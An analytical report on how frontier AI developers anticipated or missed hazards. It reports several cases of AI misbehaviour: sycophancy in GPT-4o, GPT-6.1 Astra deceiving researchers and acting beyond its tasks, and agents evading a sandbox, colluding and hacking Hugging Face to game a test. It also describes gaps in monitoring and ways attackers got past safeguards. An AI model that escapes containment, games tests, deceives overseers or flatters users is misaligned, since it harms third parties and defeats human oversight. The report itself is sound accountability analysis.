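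In response to the results, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed practical help on research that could serve either good or bad purposes. It also added two automatic checks. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model determined whether the answer was safe to show.

The trained model gave a safe response to 88 percent of difficult prompts written by specialists. The reasoning monitor caught 84 percent of dangerous content in a separate set of difficult examples. If those figures applied to the same requests and the two layers failed independently, about 2 percent of the hardest attempts would get through. The failures are probably not independent, because a prompt that disguises its purpose well enough to fool the model may also fool the monitor. In June, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher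 bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) had quoted the company as saying it needed "near perfection". OpenAI was relying on attackers needing weeks or months of help, which would give its staff time to notice and ban them.

Outsiders tested these defences before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, which began with o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards. OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing and got past some layers three times, but never all of them. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure.

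*Risky Business*, an assessment by the security non-profit NTI, praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence. The commentary *ChatGPT Agent* objected that OpenAI had not said whether it had the security controls its framework requires for a High model, and that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly have refuted a claim that it did. The objection is fair. Jailbreak tests do not examine these controls, and OpenAI's monitors would not cover a stolen copy of the model.

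OpenAI accepted false alarms, with about a third of what the reasoning monitor flagged in the difficult examples being harmless. When it released GPT-5, the company still kept the precautionary classification it had first made for an earlier product.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic took a more expensive step in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it was alarmed by the model's hacking ability. No threshold required the restriction. According to the model's system card, the decision not to release it generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic had assessed the model under that policy for chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

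The model showed early signs of very strong general abilities during training, so Anthropic, for the first time, spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before allowing widespread internal use, which began on 24 February. Later tests showed that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them by itself. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and allowed an attacker to crash a machine just by connecting to it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn such flaws into working tools and combine those tools into a complete attack.

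Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company responded on 7 April by giving the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, and that Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join.

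OpenAI once withheld GPT-2 without knowing what the model might do. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz contrasts that general caution with the specific danger of Anthropic's model, which would have let anyone with a credit card buy a supply of new attacks. The evidence for that danger came from tests, and Anthropic acted on it before any attacker had the model.

Two outside checks support Anthropic's main claim. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that this 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not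 say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

The research organisation Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen tests in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026). It estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding them. By May, reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations had risen to more than three times their 2025 level, but Anthropic's credits had paid for far more searching. In the code of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were not just hype, and that a wide release would probably have forced everyone to repair software much faster.

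The restriction gave the partners limited time, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the institute's attack simulation, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Even a few months are valuable for repairing a browser, though, and the partners did use them.

The case is a weaker example of hazard analysis than it looks. Anthropic discovered the extent of the ability by testing a finished model, and had no safeguards ready that would have made a general release acceptable. It said in April that it still needed to develop them and would try them first on a less dangerous model, as it had before Opus 4. In response to the April finding, Anthropic changed who could use the model but not its abilities. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, which one of its managers described to Axios as "deliberately more conservative".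 Anthropic's staff had been using the model for six weeks before the announcement, after a one-day review.

Anthropic gave up sales that its policy allowed, which is good evidence of its intentions. But engineers want safeguards that hold even when a company is short of money or in a hurry, and a voluntary decision doesn't guarantee that for the next model. The $100 million in credits also overstates the cost, since Anthropic was giving away its own product, valued at its own prices, to organisations that might later pay for it.

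### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a rule for its Astra model, the Critical threshold in its 2025 framework. On 7 August 2026, it announced that after tests over the previous few days, it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

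In the tests that followed, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. Astra again did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical.

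On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Under its framework, OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards. The partial pause is consistent with that rule if the new requirements were those safeguards, or if a finding of "cannot rule out" did not yet make Astra a Critical model.

Some of the safeguards existed before the finding. OpenAI had released its first model with High ability in cybersecurity in February and says it strengthened its protections against misuse with every launch after that. It developed the controls for a Critical model in the four weeks between the first announcement and Astra's release on 3 September, a date reported by the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. Developing safety controls so close to release calls for an explanation, even if the controls work.

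OpenAI's response included changes to training, unlike the restriction of Mythos. OpenAI used new methods to make Astra refuse harmful requests, and it refused 91.5 percent of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra until it had made the environment safer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. It credits other improvements in Astra's behaviour to long-running work, including changes before and during the first stage of training and more careful scoring later on, so the August finding cannot have caused all of them. These measures did not remove Astra's ability to hack, which OpenAI wanted to keep for defenders.

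It is hard to know how much of this was foresight, because some weeks earlier other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face and the company had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI says that Astra had no part in the break-in, but a spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) explained Astra's delay by saying that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time over safety. The incident also led to one of the tests that Astra passed, in which OpenAI put tempting targets around a set of very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the targets instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

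The break-in did not influence the threshold itself or the tests that showed Astra was close to it. It probably did have a considerable influence on the isolation, the monitoring and the pause. Nobody can say whether OpenAI would have slowed down as much in August without the July break-in.

Independent tests also show that Astra was a large advance. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, but neither model solved any of the most difficult. In a second set of tests, which required carrying out an attack from beginning to end, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent. Astra also solved 20 of 22 narrower challenges at least once.

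The evidence on the protections is less reassuring. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the released model went beyond its assigned tasks in independent tests, which also revealed gaps in the monitoring. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. It may have been, but a model can pass a test based on the last accident and still misbehave in some other way.

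OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company admitted this would also prevent some legitimate work on repairing flaws. Anthropic's safeguards had already caused the same problem for Hugging Face. Forlini recounts that Anthropic's models refused when Hugging Face tried to use them against the July attack, and it turned to an openly available Chinese model.

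### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled its intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks.

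Unlike the other four decisions, this one was based on a model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. A capability threshold would not have caught the problem, because a model slightly more capable than Astra would have received the same Critical rating and the same safeguards. OpenAI had also described the hazard beforehand. Its 2025 framework covered harmful actions by a model that nobody had told to attack, and on 1 September the company had named such actions as one of two routes to severe harm from Astra.

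Cancelling the launch was easier for OpenAI than it would have been for a company with nothing else to sell, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other new models that month. It still gave up a better product because of a fault its customers had not seen. The cancellation kept the model from those customers, but a tendency to deceive comes from training, so OpenAI would have to change its training to keep that tendency out of the next model.

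## When did safeguards change only after harm in public use?

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all strengthened the safeguards on a released product after somebody had used it harmfully or been harmed by it. These cases are the best evidence for the claim that developers practise fly-fix-fly, especially where somebody had described the problem years before. OpenAI also released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, despite some testers' misgivings, and withdrew it within days after users complained. Seventeen months later, the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests.

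### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered its users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

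OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. They also changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is also attributed to an interaction between components.

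Before the release, OpenAI checked the update in several ways:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered harm by malicious users. They also covered some high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it.
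- Expert testers, who spent time talking to the model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of these checks measured sycophancy. The user trial was particularly unlikely to reveal it because it measured users' approval, which engineers had partly trained the model to win through the new reward signal.

OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a less favourable account in their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss this version's sycophancy. Four said that users in the trial were more likely to come back to it daily, a measure the product team cared about.

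Managers had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. They chose the numbers, and OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

Sycophancy was already a known hazard. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's own Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not given anybody a way to stop a release because of it. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

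OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. Such a rule should lead to decisions like the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for cancelling it.

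But the earlier version was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and the company had gone back to one of those. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The most conspicuous sycophancy lasted a few days, but a milder form lasted more than four months, until ChatGPT got a less validating default model, GPT-5, in August.

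### People in distress and teenagers

OpenAI's staff had discussed the danger to vulnerable users long before ChatGPT existed. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the two reporters that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 staff looked into Replika, an app for creating artificial companions that used OpenAI's technology. Krueger tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues shared her concern, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways.

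*Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that since early 2023 OpenAI had trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm and to respond supportively. The models also directed people to crisis lines. However, these safeguards worked best in short exchanges. OpenAI acknowledged that in a long conversation the model might mention a crisis line at first and much later give an answer that broke its rules. An analyst using STPA would have had to ask whether the safeguard stopped too soon.

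Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him practical information. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not begun searching conversations for signs of distress. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline and never stopped it. If they are right, OpenAI could detect the risk but did not require anyone to respond. He died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that update cannot have contributed.

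The lawsuit also concerns a deliberate change to the rules. OpenAI's guidelines of July 2022 told the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. Shortly before GPT-4o's release in May 2024, OpenAI replaced this with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation", as TIME reported, though the model was still not allowed to encourage or enable self-harm. The family's lawyer calls these rules contradictory. A reasonable argument for the newer rule is that a flat refusal could leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. But the rule also made safety depend on the model behaving well throughout a conversation, so OpenAI needed to test long conversations.

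The parents sued in August 2025, and on 26 August OpenAI described the weakness and said parental controls would come soon. On 2 September it set out a 120-day plan that included sending some sensitive conversations to a more careful model (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). The parental controls arrived that month, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had started some of this work before the lawsuit. It had introduced break reminders and admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

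In October OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on conversations that it had selected for their difficulty. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these results, along with estimates of how many people were affected:

| Type of conversation | Acceptable answers, August model | Acceptable answers, October model | Share of weekly users showing possible signs |
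|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 0.07% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 0.15% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | 0.15% |

OpenAI had long tested models for suicide and self-harm before release. It had no such standard tests for the other two types, and the August model did much worse on them. The three sets of conversations may differ in difficulty, but the pattern fits a company that mostly fixes what it measures. OpenAI added both types to its standard safety testing for later releases. It was still working on long conversations in 2026. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new tests that simulate them, and in May OpenAI called recognising risk that emerges over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

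How much harm ChatGPT caused is uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to it, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. Some might have had a crisis anyway, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some people in crisis would be using it by chance. The courts have yet to decide who was responsible. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly accusing it of making unfounded safety claims. The families' cases were before a San Francisco court in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026). OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerge.

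### Grok's posts and pictures

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to users in public on the social network X. Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI instructed it to treat the media's subjective viewpoints as biased and "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to PolitiFact. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic comments and invoking Hitler.

xAI blamed a separate change. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update on the night of 7 July had brought obsolete instructions back into use, and xAI disabled the chatbot after 16 hours. The company said in its apology that the fault was independent of the underlying language model (KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025)). Testing the model alone would not have revealed it, so xAI needed to test the whole system after each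 change to the code or instructions.

xAI removed the obsolete code, restructured the system and published the new instructions. It also said that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. Nobody needed this incident to know that a chatbot posting automatically to a public feed might need a filter. xAI credited X's users with helping it find the problem quickly, which means that the public had done the testing.

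A more harmful case began on 29 December 2025, when X gave users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok. People used it to undress women and children in pictures or put them in sexual poses. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the more than 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women (*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, so the figure for children must rest on about 100 pictures and could be off by a fair amount without changing the conclusion.

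X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on 14 January, according to Newswav. The second change stopped users from editing pictures of real people to put them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. X could have launched the feature with that limit, since such misuse follows directly from letting strangers edit each other's photographs. Even with the limit in place, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear on 15 January.

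The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) quoted a defence of Grok that almost defines fly-fix-fly. The defence was that hacking Grok's prompts might sometimes do something unexpected, but "If that happens, we fix the bug immediately". Most of these users do not seem to have hacked anything, however. They asked for an edit, and the feature made it. The fix was also not immediate, as it took sixteen days.

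Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, which is close to asking whether anybody analysed the hazard before launch. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the investigation in October.

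### Attacks carried out with Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had directed Claude Code at about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. They got past the model's training by dividing the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be legitimate security testers.

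Anthropic closed the accounts, notified affected organisations and improved its systems for detecting such misuse. Unlike xAI, it found the activity through its own monitoring, so it had anticipated that people might misuse the model and had put a safeguard in place. But the safeguard ranked low in the order of precedence, because it alerted staff to an attack already in progress, by which time some victims had lost their data.

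### Which harms the frameworks leave out

Scale explains only some of this. Frontier safety frameworks address catastrophes, and a flattering chatbot is clearly not one. At least OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks do cover cyberattacks, but the 2025 attacks were much less severe than those the frameworks are meant to prevent. Anthropic's policy had no cyberattack threshold that would have required stronger safeguards, as was clear again when Mythos launched the following April.

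A narrow framework makes sense because senior staff have limited time, and a committee that reviewed every fault, from bad tax advice to help with engineering viruses, would probably review the most serious ones less well. In its account of the sycophantic update, OpenAI again distinguishes severe risks, which it tests for extensively before release, from "more subtle or emerging issues", which it finds partly through real-world use.

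A developer can leave a harm out of its framework and still check for it before release. OpenAI's ordinary safety tests already covered suicide, for example. The company's mistake was to have no test that could block a release for sycophancy or emotional reliance, and it has not given a reasoned case for that gap. In May 2025 it explained that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier, and that such use had not been "a primary focus". Given what its own staff had found in 2020, that explanation describes an omission. Keeping the framework narrow was a defensible choice, but OpenAI also needed a second process, equally able to stop a release, for the harms the framework left out.

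The frameworks also handle harm spread across many incidents badly. The American military standard counts a single death as catastrophic, while OpenAI's two frameworks require thousands of casualties or many deaths in a single incident. A chatbot would harm people one at a time, in separate conversations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people a week out of 800 million users. If ChatGPT contributed to a grave injury for one in 400 of them, 3,000 people would be injured. This rate is invented, and the true one may be far lower, but a company cannot rule out harm on this scale by looking only for single disasters.

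### Can users' harm be undone?

Developers can defend learning from use by arguing that these harms are recoverable and hard to find any other way. The second point has some force. Testers who talk to a model for a few days may never have a conversation like those that develop over months. Warning signs are rare, and even specialists disagree about the right answer. Clinicians who judged responses for OpenAI in 2025 agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI used real conversations to see where risks arose, and it estimates that the October update cut unsatisfactory answers by 65 to 80 percent. A company that had waited to perfect its tests would also have withheld ChatGPT from people it helped.

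But a company can learn about harm from public use only if it looks for it. OpenAI withdrew the April update because its most vocal users found the flattery ridiculous, not because it had detected harm. Altman had been receiving strange emails since March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them, and he asked colleagues to investigate. Yet the company was not searching for signs of distress, so it learned less than it could have from months of use by hundreds of millions of people.

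Trying the update on a small group first did not help much either, because the trial did not measure the harm.

The claim that the harms are recoverable is weaker. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o in a day, and users who had only found the newer one annoying lost almost nothing. But repairing a product cannot reverse a death, remove every copy of a woman's altered photograph from the internet, or undo the theft of an organisation's data.

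Under OpenAI's criteria, harm that cannot be remedied is a reason to plan ahead. A suicide is as impossible to remedy as a pandemic, though it does not meet the criterion of scale. The smaller scale may justify a smaller team and a cheaper test, but not waiting for the first death to find out whether a safeguard keeps working through a long conversation.

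## Were the 2026 escapes from test environments foreseen?

An AI model can also do harm before its developer releases it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a very difficult hacking test. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

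OpenAI had foreseen the general danger, and some of its staff saw agents reach the internet without permission six weeks before the attack. But it had not foreseen the route they would take or how well they would organise. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, starting in April. Both companies already had safeguards that would probably have helped, but had not applied them to these tests.

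### What OpenAI had anticipated

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework had warned that a model good at hacking might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring. That warning fits the July incident quite well and is specific enough to count as identifying the hazard beforehand. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the test environment had controls meant to prevent uncontrolled outside connections, block forbidden destinations, and keep track of what a model did on the network.

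The framework's requirements did not match this warning. During testing of a High model, the framework required only security controls, which mainly guard against theft. It required safeguards against the model's own actions only once large-scale internal use began. This test involved tens of thousands of agents, but it did not obviously count as "use".

OpenAI's public plans also concentrated on human attackers. In December 2025, OpenAI said it expected that people might be able to misuse any company's frontier model for cyberattacks, and that it was working with other developers on threat models for such misuse. Planning for misuse leads to safeguards that limit what customers can do with a model, such as refusal training and classifiers. Companies remove these safeguards when they want to measure a model's full ability.

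A public precedent existed by then. In April 2026, Anthropic's testers told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sandbox. It succeeded, messaged a researcher and published details of what it had done, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). Because the testers had asked for an escape, the case was stronger evidence that a model could escape than that one would try to unasked.

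### Which safeguards were running

During the July tests, OpenAI relied on the sandbox, network restrictions and ordinary security monitoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) says two other kinds of protection were missing.

The first was the set of safeguards that customers' models run with, including standing instructions to stay within bounds, classifiers, and a second model that reviews risky actions. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT instructions and supporting software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The reviewing model would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

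The second was monitoring the models' reasoning. Frontier models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI uses other AI systems to check it for signs of misbehaviour. It ran these monitors on many of its large training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests.

OpenAI had a good reason to leave out the first kind, since it wanted to measure the models' full ability. But a monitor that only reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff would not lower the model's score, so that reason does not explain why the monitors were off.

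OpenAI says it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. A hacking test with the usual safeguards removed seems to belong in that category. If OpenAI left it out mainly because the sandbox was supposed to be sealed, then the decision not to monitor depended on the sandbox holding, and both protections failed together.

OpenAI estimates that its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it is for the system as it stood in August, after OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve detection of this behaviour. The July version might have raised the alarm later or missed the activity. OpenAI had also already had several alarms, and another would have helped only if somebody acted on it.

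### The signs from May to July

The agents' activity centred on a shared service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | None that OpenAI describes |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices this and the messages | The significance does not reach the leaders who handle the July outage |
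| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, and responders trace it to ExploitGym and find the agents' message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared service fails, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI repairs and rebuilds it, then resumes hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | None until an alarm on 19 July |
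| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in on 20 July |

In the first week of July, OpenAI practised fly-fix-fly on a small scale. It ran the tests, something broke, staff repaired the faults they had found and reported a flaw to the maker of the software, and the tests started again. Within about a day the agents had found another way out. The repairs were sensible, but they dealt with the routes the agents had already used. An engineer analysing the hazard would have started from the dangerous state, in which supposedly isolated agents were communicating and reaching the internet, and looked for everything else that could produce it before restarting the tests.

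According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. Yet OpenAI's responders had found the board on 27 June, and another team had seen signs of it in May. Carlucci and colleagues had worried that an order to stop an agent might come too late, but at OpenAI, people with incomplete information decided that no such order was needed.

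Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had brought in the FBI by the time the companies spoke around 20 July, according to The Decoder, a technology news site citing Reuters.

More signs became public over the following weeks. In early August, OpenAI researchers said that agents had breached the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before the attack (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI says that the May activity came from unrelated work and that it has no evidence connecting the accounts used then with the July break-in. The May activity could still serve as a warning, because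 in both cases agents stuck on a task left their environment and used other people's Hugging Face accounts to look for help.

Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI mostly agrees. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary it published the same day says they "should have".

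### The dispute over foreseeability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said the company underestimated the model. One of OpenAI's research leads made a similar defence in September. If the agents' ability was a surprise, a sandbox that had seemed adequate became inadequate without anyone being careless.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' hacking ability was not surprising, because several independent tests had already shown that frontier models could find unknown flaws in real software and combine them into attacks. In one of Irregular's tests, the company reported, GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that played a smaller part in the break-in, had found new flaws in widely used software. The UK AI Security Institute had found that the same model could consistently take over a simulated company network. Epoch AI published the analysis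 with hindsight, one day after OpenAI's disclosure, but based it on earlier results.

Epoch AI's claim is only about ability. It says the details of the incident would have been hard to predict, and it treats the model's decision to attack as a separate and very important matter. There was some earlier evidence on that matter too. The AI Security Institute had described a model that received an impossible hacking task by accident and tried to get into the testing infrastructure instead. For about a decade, OpenAI has studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

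Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem in July. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had given some agents far more time to reason than its customers' models get, and those that reasoned longer were more likely to join in. OpenAI could have counted the unsolved tasks before the test, but it would have been harder to predict that they would lead agents to break into another company.

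The agents' cooperation was the least predictable part of the incident, which OpenAI calls the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Wijk and colleagues found that agents achieved things together that they could not have done alone, partly because some were willing to risk failing their own task to get information for the others. A test that scores each agent separately would not measure this cooperation. "We underestimated the model" may therefore mean that the company judged a single agent correctly but misjudged a thousand working together.

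OpenAI did not need to foresee the agents' behaviour to contain it, just as engineers can fit a relief valve to a boiler without knowing what will raise the pressure. ExploitGym measures whether a model can discover and exploit software flaws, so OpenAI had particular reason to expect attacks on the software around the agents. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. A second barrier with a different design, or a monitor, would have guarded against that possibility.

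The best evidence that somebody inside OpenAI saw the weakness is a *New York Times* report of 29 September, whose opening Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Months before the incident, two employees emailed executives to say that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

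The newspaper saw the emails, so its report does not rely only on the employees' memories. The report describes a warning about the same gap that OpenAI later identified as a cause. It doesn't establish that the employees predicted an escape, because they also worried about securing the models, which could have meant preventing theft. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for such reports, but needs to move faster, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. In that reply, he defended the company's general conduct and did not deny the exchange.

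Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, attributes the decision to greed. The emails support the narrower conclusion that the release date took priority over a specific request for monitoring. Executives may have believed that the sandbox made monitoring unnecessary, and they had little direct evidence otherwise until late May.

California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable company would have expected this general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. By that standard, OpenAI's framework and the signs from May and June would matter much more than the novelty of the agents' methods.

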